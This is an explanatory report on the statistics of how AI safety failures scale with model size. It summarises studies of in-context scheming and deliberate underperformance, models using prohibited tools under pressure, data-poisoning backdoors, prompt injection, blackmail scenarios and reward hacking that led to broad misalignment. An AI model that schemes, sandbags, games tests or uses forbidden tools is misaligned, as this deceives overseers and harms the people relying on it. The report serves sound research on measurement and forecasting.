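*More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (Apollo Research, 2025) compared newer models from three companies with an older model from each company. It tested for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal, for example by deceiving its developers or deliberately doing badly on a test. The more capable models schemed more on average, but the results "vary wildly" between tasks and models. In several cases, a more capable model schemed significantly more on some tasks and significantly less on others. The comparison had no numerical scale axis, so although it suggests that scheming increases with capability,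 it gives no slope to extrapolate.

Apollo Research also warned that most of these tests mix a model's ability to scheme with its willingness. A model that schemes in 70% of trials may be more willing than one that schemes in 30%, but no better at it. Post-training can change a model's willingness without moving it along the parameter axis. An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed about twice as often as the released version when the prompt did not press it to pursue its goal, but there was no significant difference when the prompt did.

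*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure willingness separately. It gave 12 models office-style tasks with two tools, a safe one and one that the instructions prohibited because of the harm it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and the prohibited tool was at least as easy to use. The models then received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, and a model failed a task if it used the prohibited tool at any point. Across 5,874 tasks, the failure rate ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both were among their developers' strongest models at the time.

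The correlation between safety (100% minus the failure rate) and a model's rating on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) was about 0.10. With 12 models, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.50 to 0.64. This rules out a very close link between safety and chat rating, but not a moderate one. Trends within a family can also differ from the trend across all the models. In the Llama 3.1 family, the failure rate fell from 66.5% at 8B to 55.4% at 70B. In tests without urgent messages, the failure rate rose from 3.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 36.5% for the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

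Later studies have found both strong and weak correlations between alignment and capability. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) combined 37 behaviours into a general measure of alignment, which correlated at 0.72 with a capability index across 19 models, though self-preservation seemed to go against the general pattern. The same approximation gives an interval of about 0.39 to 0.88 for this correlation, which overlaps with the interval for PropensityBench, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to. In a simulated market, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no correlation between 12 models' capability ranks and their rates of misaligned messages. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between capability and a misalignment score weakened from −0.45 to −0.16 as the number of models grew from 21 to 40.

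*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) shows the effect of the test more directly, because it used the same 15 models and the same capability score throughout. The correlation between capability and persuasiveness ranged from 0.90, when models argued for subjective opinions, to −0.57, when they had to argue for false claims. More capable models were more likely to refuse to argue for false claims. Persuasiveness could therefore appear to rise or fall with capability, depending on whether the test gave models a reason to refuse.

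### One result with opposite trends

In research on data poisoning, the choice between a count and a percentage can reverse the conclusion. Poisoning means putting harmful examples into a model's training data. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Researchers want to know whether larger models are more vulnerable, and the survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) described the evidence as limited and somewhat conflicting.

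Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models trained on much more clean text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, but 100 were not.

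| | 600M model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12B | 260B |
| Poisoned documents that were enough | 250 | 250 |
| Their share of training tokens | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

A plot of the number of documents an attacker needs against model size is level, which makes larger models seem no more vulnerable than small ones. If the plot shows the percentage of the training data instead, the line falls by a factor of 22 and larger models seem much more vulnerable. Earlier work on this kind of training had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. At 0.1%, for example, the attacker would need 12 million tokens for the smallest model and 260 million for the largest, which made attacks on larger models seem less practical.

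The level line is approximate because Souly and colleagues tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents. The number needed at each model size could be anywhere from just over 100 to 250. Over a 22-fold range of sizes, this allows a power law with an exponent between about −0.3 and 0.3, so the number needed may still rise or fall slowly as models grow. If success depended on the percentage of poisoned documents, the exponent would be 1, which the results clearly rule out. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in the paper's fine-tuning experiments, which used from 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples.

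In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) had earlier compared models at the same percentage of poisoned data and found larger models more vulnerable. They fine-tuned 24 models, from 1.5B to 72B parameters, on datasets in which up to 2% of the examples were harmful. After five passes through the data, larger models had learned significantly more unwanted behaviour in two of three experiments. The third, which tested a backdoor, showed a similar trend that was not statistically significant. Within the Gemma-2 family, however, larger models appeared less vulnerable.

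Every dataset in that study had 5,000 examples, so at a given percentage, every model was trained on the same number of harmful examples (100 at 2%) and the same amount of clean data. In Souly and colleagues' main experiments, larger models were trained on more clean data. The two studies are consistent if larger models learn more from each harmful example and extra clean data weakens the effect a little. Souly and colleagues interpret the results this way and expect larger models trained on more data to become increasingly vulnerable.

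For some effects of poisoning, neither the number nor the percentage of poisoned examples is enough to predict the effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports cases where the effect was strongest at an intermediate percentage, and where adding clean data to a fixed number of poisoned examples made it stronger. The percentage may be a more natural axis for general damage to a model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that the loss of quality on clean text approximately follows a power law in the poisoned percentage, although the exponent changes with model size and training time.

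A backdoor that takes a fixed number of harmful documents to implant can seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose such documents make up a constant share of the web, so that the training data for Souly and colleagues' 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B models would contain 30, 100, 350 and 650 of them, respectively. If 100 documents are too few and 250 are enough, only the 7B and 13B models acquire the backdoor. Plotted against parameter count, the backdoor seems to emerge between 2B and 7B, although 250 documents would also have implanted it in the 600M model.

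## How many models and training runs a trend needs

Many trends relating AI failures to scale are based on a few models, several of them from the same developer, and on one training run of each. Such a trend can miss a reversal, reflect differences between developers rather than in model size, or depend on chance events during training.

### Reversals between and beyond the tested sizes

Suppose accurate tests show that the models in a family give honest answers 90% of the time at 1B parameters, 75% at 4B, 65% at 16B, 75% at 64B and 90% at 256B. A researcher who tests only the smallest and largest models finds no change. A researcher who tests only the three smallest finds a steep decline, and a straight line fitted to their results on a logarithmic size axis gives a forecast of 39% for the 256B model.

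The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks that larger models do worse, gave awards to eleven tasks based on results from models of up to 280B parameters. Wei, Kim and colleagues then tested Google's PaLM models on those tasks at 1B, 8B, 62B and 540B parameters (*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, 2022). Once they included the 540B model, performance still declined steadily on only four tasks. It fell and then recovered on six others, and rose throughout on the last.

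The researchers suspect, but did not test, that these tasks contain an easier "distractor task" that medium-sized models learn first. One task tells the model to treat numbers as text and asks for the first digit of 998+109. The answer is 9, but a model that has learned to add may work out 1107 and answer 1. A small model can only guess, and a large enough model should follow the instruction. The 540B model's performance had not yet recovered on this task.

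The prize's own report, *Inverse Scaling* (2023), notes that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on three of the six tasks. It also describes a reversal in the other direction on the prompt injection task, in which the text a model is processing contains an instruction the model should ignore. Performance improved with size and then got worse, so testing only the smaller models would have been falsely reassuring.

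It takes at least three model sizes to see a trend reverse, and even then the reversal may come from one unusual model. A few models much larger or smaller than the rest can also determine the whole trend. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) found a correlation of 0.89 between size and similarity to brain activity in six Qwen2.5 models. Four of them were below 10B parameters, and according to the paper, the result is sensitive to the other two, at 32B and 72B.

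### Models from the same family

Researchers can fill gaps between sizes with models from other developers, but those models differ in more than size. In this invented example, three developers each release three models:

| Family | Sizes | Failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1B, 3B, 9B | 12%, 10%, 8% |
| B | 9B, 27B, 81B | 22%, 20%, 18% |
| C | 81B, 243B, 729B | 32%, 30%, 28% |

In every family, the failure rate falls by 2 percentage points each time size triples, but a straight line through all nine models rises by 3.6 points per tripling, with a correlation of 0.79. The line rises because the developers of the larger models happen to produce models that fail more often at every size. For a model three times the size of the largest in family C, the pooled line forecasts a failure rate of 34%, compared with 26% from the family's own trend.

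Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) splits a pooled correlation r into two parts:

r = η_x·η_y·r_between + √((1 − η_x²)(1 − η_y²))·r_within

Here r_between is the correlation between the family averages, and r_within is the correlation that remains after subtracting each family's averages. The terms η_x² and η_y² are the shares of the variation in size and in failure rate that lie between families. In the example, r_between is 1, r_within is −1, and the two shares are 0.80 and 0.96. The first part is 0.88 and the second is −0.09, so the differences between developers hide the trend that all three families share.

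An analyst can avoid this by giving each family its own starting level, which recovers the fall of 2 points. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual test results, also lets each family have its own slope. In simplified form, its model for family f is

y = (a + a_f) + (b + b_f)·log N,

where a and b describe the typical family, and a_f and b_f are this family's departures from it. The fit needs several families with several sizes each, since a family with only one model cannot show how failures change within it.

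Models from one family also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared how 105 models answered one-word requests such as naming a fruit. Of the 93 models with a relative in the study, 56 answered most like a relative. About 43 would have if models shared only a general tendency towards common or rare answers.

Biologists have the same problem with related species, and *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) explains that in extreme cases many species count as only one observation. In a simple case with F families of m models, where ρ is the correlation between relatives, an average over all the models is as precise as one over

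F·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. With five families of four models and a correlation of 0.6, the 20 models count as about 7. A trend that depends on comparing families loses precision in a similar way. A trend within families may lose little, because subtracting one relative's result from another's removes what they have in common. According to *INCLUDE-2.0*, an analyst who ignores these relationships gets confidence intervals that are too narrow.

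### An audit that added more models

Wang and colleagues, in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, showed how quickly conclusions can change as a sample grows. They ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers to test whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one benchmark in place of another. R-Judge tests whether a model can label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. AgentHarm measures how much of each harmful task an agent completes. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to prompt injection. They compared the results using rank correlations, which measure how similarly two scores order the models.

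Among seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge tended to be less safe on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value. Unrelated scores would produce correlations that large about as often, so the original seven models were very weak evidence of a trade-off. With 18 models, unrelated scores would produce a correlation that large only about 4% of the time. Even the larger sample did not settle whether there is a trade-off, because the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when the researchers left out one developer at a time.

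A second early result depended on both the number of models and the metric. A model's specificity on R-Judge is the share of harmless records it labels correctly. The correlation between specificity and scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, was 0.85 for the first nine models and 0.16 for 20. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of harmless and unsafe records labelled correctly. Its correlation with MMLU across the same 20 models was 0.71, and stayed between 0.66 and 0.82 whichever developer the researchers left out. The same R-Judge answers therefore seem closely related to general knowledge when scored by balanced accuracy, but almost unrelated when scored by specificity.

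R-Judge's official metric, F1, also had a high correlation with MMLU (0.76), but it has a different flaw, which is that a program can outscore some models by labeling every record unsafe. F1 combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. If a share π of the records are unsafe, a program that labels them all unsafe scores 2π/(1 + π). On R-Judge, where π is 0.527, that is 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

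Adding models also weakened the audit's link between capability and misalignment, from a correlation of −0.45 among 21 models to −0.16 among 40. The researchers put models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information, and scored each model on how often it avoided doing so. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A negative correlation means more capable models tended to behave worse. The correlation was +0.54 among the first six models added and +0.01 among the other 13.

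The data cannot show that the trend disappeared either, although it looks that way. The 95% interval for the original correlation already included zero, and so did the interval for the change, which ran from −0.25 to +0.78. Before testing the last 13 models, the researchers predicted that the pooled correlation would be between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude the original value of −0.44. The estimate was in the predicted range, but its interval included −0.44. A different mix of developers does not explain the weaker correlation, because sets of 21 models with the original mix had a median correlation of −0.17.

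The pooled figure also hides very different results within developers:

| Developer | Models | Correlation between capability and safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 |

The table does not show that greater capability makes Anthropic's models safer and Mistral's more dangerous. Four models in random order have a correlation of at least 0.4 in absolute value three quarters of the time, and of exactly 1 or −1 one time in twelve. The table is a good reason to distrust the pooled trend as a forecast for any one developer, but it is not enough to forecast each of the six developers separately.

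Wang and colleagues' audit found one stronger relationship. After adjusting for general knowledge, safety on AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Resampling developers gave an interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so some correlation is expected. The researchers treat all their analyses as exploratory because they planned each stage after seeing earlier results. They also ran each model only once per benchmark.

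### When training runs fall into two clusters

Even a large sample of unrelated models usually includes only one training run of each. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers hundreds of times to find out how much this matters. In one task, models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on 40-digit numbers. They ran 200 seeds at each size, varying either the width of a six-layer model or the number of layers from 1 to 12. At many sizes, the runs split into a low-scoring and a high-scoring cluster.

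As models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high. But the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. A second task, counting from one number to another, used 250 seeds at each size. Models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and had to produce sequences of 60. When the researchers plotted one seed at a time, some seeds gave an abrupt jump and others an almost straight line. The score jumps when the run at one size is in the low-scoring cluster and the run at the next size is in the high-scoring one, but rises smoothly when every run comes from the same cluster and that cluster gradually improves.

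An invented failure shows how often a single run per size would mislead. Suppose that at every size a run ends with a failure rate of either 5% or 85%, and that only the chance of the high rate changes:

| Size | Chance of the 85% rate | Average over many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 10% | 13% |
| 3B | 30% | 29% |
| 9B | 50% | 45% |
| 27B | 70% | 61% |
| 81B | 90% | 77% |

The average failure rate rises by a steady 16 percentage points from each model size to the next. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump, which could come between any two neighbouring sizes, and a 41% chance of seeing the failure rate fall at least once as models grow. The average also describes individual models poorly, because no 9B model fails at the average rate of 45%.

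Zhao and colleagues also found clusters in more realistic settings. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions, generally with 80 resets per mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the text, the 0.5B runs split into two groups. Some models had not learned to answer in the required format and scored near zero, while the rest scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The 1.5B runs all scored around 25% or higher.

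They also trained 80 seeds of small language models with three to six layers to turn statements into questions. In one training mixture, the three-layer models averaged about 70% on a test that required the correct grammatical rule. The six-layer models had a higher average, and most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned a wrong rule and applied it consistently.

All-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain these clusters. In the addition task, the runs still clustered under a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token in an answer. The loss also clustered in the MMLU and grammar experiments, although the general training loss formed one smooth group. Some of the abruptness was real, since the high-scoring cluster in the addition task appeared suddenly once models had three layers, or a width of two attention heads. Most runs reached that cluster only at larger sizes,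 so a single run per size would tend to put the threshold too high.

Changes in the share of successful runs can even reverse the trend in an average. As models in the counting task got wider, average accuracy fell and then rose, although average accuracy among successful runs improved steadily. These experiments used toy models or partly reset ones, and none measured a safety failure, so they show what can happen in a scaling curve but not how often it happens.

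### Safety behaviour across repeated runs

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model admits that it failed to solve a puzzle, which matters more directly for safety. They used reinforcement learning (training by reward) on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded only correct solutions. Across 20 runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of failures the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%, while the share of puzzles it solved ranged only from 34% to 49%.

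Very small differences changed the outcome. The researchers kept the seed and data the same and changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which slightly altered the rounding. Across six such settings, the rate of admitting failure ranged from 19% to 85%. In another test, ten runs continued from the same model, halfway through training, and ended between 11% and 88%. This was the widest spread in eight such tests.

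The standard deviation across the 20 original runs was 19 percentage points. If two model sizes had the same mean and this much variation, single runs of each would differ by about 21 points on average. In *SSP-Bench*, unsafe answers rose by about 8 points from Gemma-3 1B to 27B. Unsafe answers may vary much less between runs than admissions of failure do, but a forecaster would need to check this before attributing the rise to model size.

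The instability persisted in larger models. The standard deviation was 28 points across 19 runs at 7B, and eight runs at 32B ranged from 6% to 63% on a conservative measure. Feng and colleagues do not claim a trend with size, because puzzle-solving also varied more in these models and the 32B experiment used a different set-up. Smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models did not show as large a spread.

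Their best explanation is that behaviour varies when training does not specify it. When the training examples included the phrase "Thanks for the question" with no rule for when to use it, runs later used it anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Penalising drift from the starting model on failed puzzles also reduced the variation between runs in how often models admitted failure, by about half at 1.5B parameters and two thirds at 7B.

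Studies of ordinary capabilities fit this explanation. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14M to 410M parameters. Benchmark accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, apart from two outlying runs, but models that differed only in seed agreed just moderately on individual answers. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), three seeds of a 32B model trained by reinforcement learning on coding problems had success rates within about a percentage point of each other, and the rates of different coding errors were also stable. Developers train directly for these abilities, so honesty about failure may not be as reproducible.

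In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on coding problems whose tests it could cheat. Runs that learned to cheat became broadly misaligned, while runs that never did showed no such increase in misalignment. This difference could plausibly split misalignment results into two clusters, and an average over both would depend heavily on how many runs happened to discover the cheating methods.

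They also tested whether extra training on documents that present this cheating as acceptable would prevent the misalignment. Misalignment increased instead, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so if the documents had no effect, the chance that all four runs with them would score highest is 1 in 126. A few runs can therefore establish a large effect, provided the analyst counts runs and not the thousands of answers they produce.

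### Forecasting a model that will be trained once

Developers can test a finished model many times, but repeating its training costs far more. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) gives this as the reason most of its results use a single model. Frontier models cost much more to train, and developers usually train them once. Extra test questions measure that one model's failure rate more precisely, but they don't show how another run would have turned out.

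The formula for tests that find no failures also applies to training runs. If one run ends in the low-failure cluster, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a run ends in the high-failure cluster is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. Three such runs lower the bound to 63%, and ten lower it to 26%. A few runs also give only an imprecise estimate of ordinary variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points in accuracy from three seeds, with an interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

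Repeated runs take much less compute at small sizes. If developers increase training text in proportion to parameters, one 10B run takes as much compute as a hundred 1B runs. Developers can also repeat only the post-training, which was enough to produce the differences Feng and colleagues measured. They can't use either method to predict which cluster the frontier model will fall into. In the invented example, the most useful forecast for the 9B model is an even chance of a 5% or an 85% failure rate, and the developer has to test the finished model to learn which. If the developer trains it again, even with the same data and settings, the new model needs its own test.

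## How the choice of curve changes the forecast

A forecaster who has accurate failure rates for several model sizes still has to choose a curve to extend them. Curves that fit the tested models similarly well can produce very different forecasts for the next one. Suppose models with 1B, 10B and 100B parameters fail in 1%, 4% and 16% of trials, and the forecaster wants to predict the failure rate of a 1,000B model.

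### Three forecasts from the same three points

The right transformation of the failure rate p turns each of three common curves into a straight line. With three equally spaced points, the least-squares forecast of the next transformed value is the average of the three, plus the last value minus the first.

A straight line in log size uses p itself. The average is 7% and the difference is 15 points, so the forecast is 22%.

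A logistic curve, the S-shaped kind that Ruan and colleagues fitted, uses the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which here are −4.60, −3.18 and −1.66. Adding the difference between the last and first values, 2.94, to the average of all three, −3.14, gives a forecast log odds of about −0.2, or a failure rate of 45%.

A power law uses the logarithm of p. Each rate is exactly four times the one before, so the forecast is 4 × 16% = 64%.

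| Parameters | Measured rate | 95% interval from 100 trials | Straight line | Logistic curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% | −0.5% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 10B | 4% | 1.1% to 9.9% | 7.0% | 4.1% | 4% |
| 100B | 16% | 9.4% to 24.7% | 14.5% | 15.8% | 16% |
| 1,000B | not yet trained | | 22% | 45% | 64% |

With 100 trials per model, the data cannot rule out any of the three curves, even the straight line, which looks worst because it gives the smallest model a negative failure rate when fitted to the percentages. Fitting a line to the failure counts instead gives rates of 0.8%, 7.1% and 13.3%, all inside the intervals, and a forecast of 20%. If that line were correct, the counts would fit it at least this badly about one time in eight.

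With 1,000 trials per model and the same measured rates, the analyst could reject the straight line. Telling the other two curves apart is much harder because p/(1 − p) is almost equal to p when p is small, so the lower part of a logistic curve is almost a power law. If the power law were true, the developer would need nearly 80,000 trials per model for a 50% chance of rejecting the logistic curve. Adding a 300B model would not help much, since the two curves predict failure rates of 27% and 31% for it.

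A single extra failure can also change the forecasts. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 26% chance of failing at least twice in 100 trials. If the 1B model fails twice instead of once, the power-law forecast drops from 64% to 40% and the logistic forecast from 45% to 34%, while the straight-line forecast hardly changes.

The power law cannot hold beyond about 2.1 trillion parameters, where its predicted failure rate passes 100%, and it predicts 256% at 10 trillion. The logistic curve avoids this by assuming a ceiling, usually 100%, but the true ceiling may be lower. If the model refuses half of the requests regardless of its size, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 50% fits the three points about as well and forecasts 34%. The analyst cannot determine the ceiling from failure rates of 16% and below.

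### How often real tasks follow a simple curve

Researchers have more data on ordinary benchmarks than on failures, and even there simple curves often fit badly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their own models. Gadre and colleagues had proposed that performance y depends on loss L as

y = a·exp(cL) + b,

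so that a plot of y against exp(cL) is a straight line. Lourie and colleagues found smooth, predictable improvement of this kind on only 18 tasks, or 39%.

They sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups. As loss fell, performance got worse on some tasks (inverse scaling) and changed direction on others (nonmonotonic). Some tasks improved with a lot of scatter (noisy), and some had no visible trend (trendless). On the rest (breakthrough), performance followed an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning.

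The 39% figure is the share of tasks that fit one kind of curve in one set of experiments, not the share that anyone could predict. A forecaster with models on the rising part of a breakthrough curve might do well with a logistic fit. The paper also gives no numerical rule for sorting tasks by curve, so another analyst might classify a few differently. But the tasks are standard, and Lourie and colleagues easily found irregular trends among them.

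They also showed that the choice of text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison. Comparing models trained on different text requires a common validation corpus, the text on which every model's loss is measured. The researchers compared models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, the RedPajama models did better than C4 models at the same loss when loss was measured on C4. The C4 models did better when it was measured on a collection of computer code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did much better at a given loss when it was measured on the code.

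Both plots showed the same models and answers. Only the horizontal positions differed, because training on C4 and training on RedPajama affect a model's loss on code differently. A safety researcher who plots deception against loss therefore has to choose a validation corpus, and should check whether the trend holds with a different one.

The same task can also produce differently shaped curves in different studies. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of Magnusson and colleagues, which shared some training text and ten tasks. On CommonsenseQA, performance changed direction in Gadre's data but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. The two studies used different model designs and prompts, and Gadre's version of the test had fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre's data but none in Magnusson's, because Magnusson's models covered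 too narrow a range of loss. MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the curves differed in shape and noise. Lourie and colleagues excluded one of the ten shared tasks because the software Gadre's team used had contained a wrong answer key.

All of this evidence comes from two projects, which may share biases. Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods may make such curves more reliable, but for now they advise researchers to check that a curve fits in their own setting before extrapolating it.

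### Trends that turn round

A straight line, a logistic curve and a power law can each rise or fall, but none can change direction. If the true trend reverses beyond the largest tested model, all three will forecast the wrong direction beyond that point, however well they fit the existing data.

This happened to several tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize once Wei and colleagues added PaLM 540B, which took about five times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. GPT-4, a later model, provides a clearer test of extrapolation, because a forecaster who extended the earlier declines would have been right about one task and completely wrong about another. In Hindsight Neglect, a task described in *Inverse Scaling*, a model must judge whether a bet was wise when a good bet has lost or a bad one has won. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again for GPT-3.5, then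 jumped to 100% for GPT-4. In Memo Trap, a model must end a famous saying with an unusual word, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.

GPT-4 may not belong on the same curve as GPT-3, since OpenAI changed more than the model's size. But a developer forecasting its next model has the same problem, because that model will usually differ in training as well as size.

The direction of the trend can also depend on the prompt. On four tasks, performance had still declined steadily as models grew. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to each prompt, performance on three of these tasks fell and then recovered with model size, and on the fourth it stayed level. A curve fitted to the original results would have poorly predicted how the same models performed with the added example.

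### Power laws with a break

A more flexible curve can include a change of slope. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, joined several power laws smoothly into one curve. With a single break, their formula is

y = a + k·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f),

where x is scale and y is the measured quantity. The break is at x = d, and f sets how gradual it is. On logarithmic axes, with a subtracted, the slope is −c₀ well before the break and −(c₀ + c₁) well after it. If the two slopes have opposite signs, the curve turns round. With more breaks it can also describe double descent, in which, as *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) explains, error falls, suddenly rises and then falls again.

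A curve with one break has six constants, and each further break adds three, so measurements at a few model sizes cannot determine them all. In the invented example, one such curve follows the power law up to 300B parameters and then levels off sharply. It passes through the three measured rates exactly and forecasts 31% for the 1,000B model.

Caballero and colleagues compared their broken power law with four simpler curves on published results, fitting each to the smaller scales and testing it on larger ones. The broken power law gave the best forecast on 69% of image classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. A later formula, from *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), beat the formulas it was compared with on 61% of image tasks and 89% of language tasks. The best curve in such a comparison can still be inaccurate, and broken power laws did less well in the next set of tests.

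*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network to forecast benchmark accuracy without choosing a formula. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves, even though the logistic curves used the true future loss. Broken power laws also used the true future loss and were less accurate than logistic curves on six of ten benchmarks. Both kinds of curve had about four times as much error on new model families as on new runs of familiar models. These forecasts mostly cover a training run after its first 20%, so they are not direct evidence about forecasting a larger model from smaller ones.

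Data from before a sharp break contain almost no sign of it. Caballero and colleagues trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers and varied the number of training examples, averaging over more than 1,000 seeds at each point. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 examples. The broken power law predicted the rest of the curve only when the fit included points from runs with at least 720 examples. When they simulated the same curve without noise, which is equivalent to using unlimited seeds, the fit still needed points up to about 415.

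A flexible curve can describe a break after the tested models have passed it, but it cannot be used to predict a sharp break ahead. Loss thresholds, such as the one Du and colleagues found for exam questions, are hard to forecast for the same reason. Caballero and colleagues also found that performance is harder to forecast along model size than along the amount of training data, because results vary more between runs. Results from seven sizes of GPT-3 were enough to forecast the eighth on some tasks, but many other tasks would have required considerably more sizes.

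### The effort needed to correct a failure

Canale applied power laws to safety differently, by measuring the effort needed to bring a failure under a fixed target. This effort is aN^b, where N is the number of parameters. If b is 0.5, a model 100 times larger takes 10 times the effort to correct. If b is 1, effort grows in proportion to size. If b is above 1, effort grows faster than size and takes up a growing share of any budget proportional to size. Effort has no upper limit, so this power law avoids the problem of forecasts above 100%.

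Canale first reanalysed public data from Howe and colleagues, who had trained spam classifiers, built on the open Pythia models, to resist attacks. In each round of training, an automated search altered some messages to fool the model, which then trained on both altered and ordinary messages. Canale registered the analysis before looking at the outcomes, and measured how much compute it took to reduce the attack's success rate to 10% without losing more than two points of accuracy on ordinary messages.

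Across eight model sizes from 7.6M to 2.6B parameters, with two seeds each, the exponent was 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times the compute. As a share of pretraining compute, this fell from roughly 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. When Canale refitted the curve without the largest model, the compute that model actually needed fell within the prediction interval.

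The exponent may be too low because the training procedure changed with model size. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, and the attack strengthened more slowly over the longer runs. This plausibly made the small models seem to need more training to correct than they did. Among the four smallest models, which shared the same procedure, the exponent was 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87. The exponent is also specific to one training method. When the models trained against a weaker attack, none reached the target, so no exponent could be estimated.

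In a second preregistered study, Canale used the same procedure to train Qwen2.5 models at seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B. In each run, Canale kept the original model fixed and trained a small adapter on examples of better behaviour until the failure rate met the target at two successive checkpoints. Accuracy on MMLU also had to stay within two points of its starting value. Each size had three seeds, except 72B, which had one.

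The truthfulness test counted false answers to questions about common misconceptions. The test of stated dispositions counted answers that favoured behaviour such as seeking power or resisting correction. In the sycophancy test, a fictional user gave an opinion and then asked a question, and Canale counted answers that matched the user's view.

| Failure | Target rate | Exponent b | Interval used for the verdict | Compute at 72B relative to 0.5B, from the fit |
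|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.8 times |
| Risky stated dispositions | 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 11 times |
| Sycophancy | 55% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 83 times |

The 72B model is 144 times larger than the smallest, so even 83 times the compute is less than proportional to the increase in size. Under the rule Canale had registered, scaling helps if the whole interval is below 0.9. False answers and risky dispositions meet this condition, but the result for sycophancy is undetermined.

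A failure's rate and the effort needed to correct it can follow different trends as models grow. Before any correction, the share of answers that matched the user's view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, but the number of examples needed to correct this sycophancy did not clearly rise. A plot of the failure rate alone would suggest that sycophancy becomes a much bigger problem with size.

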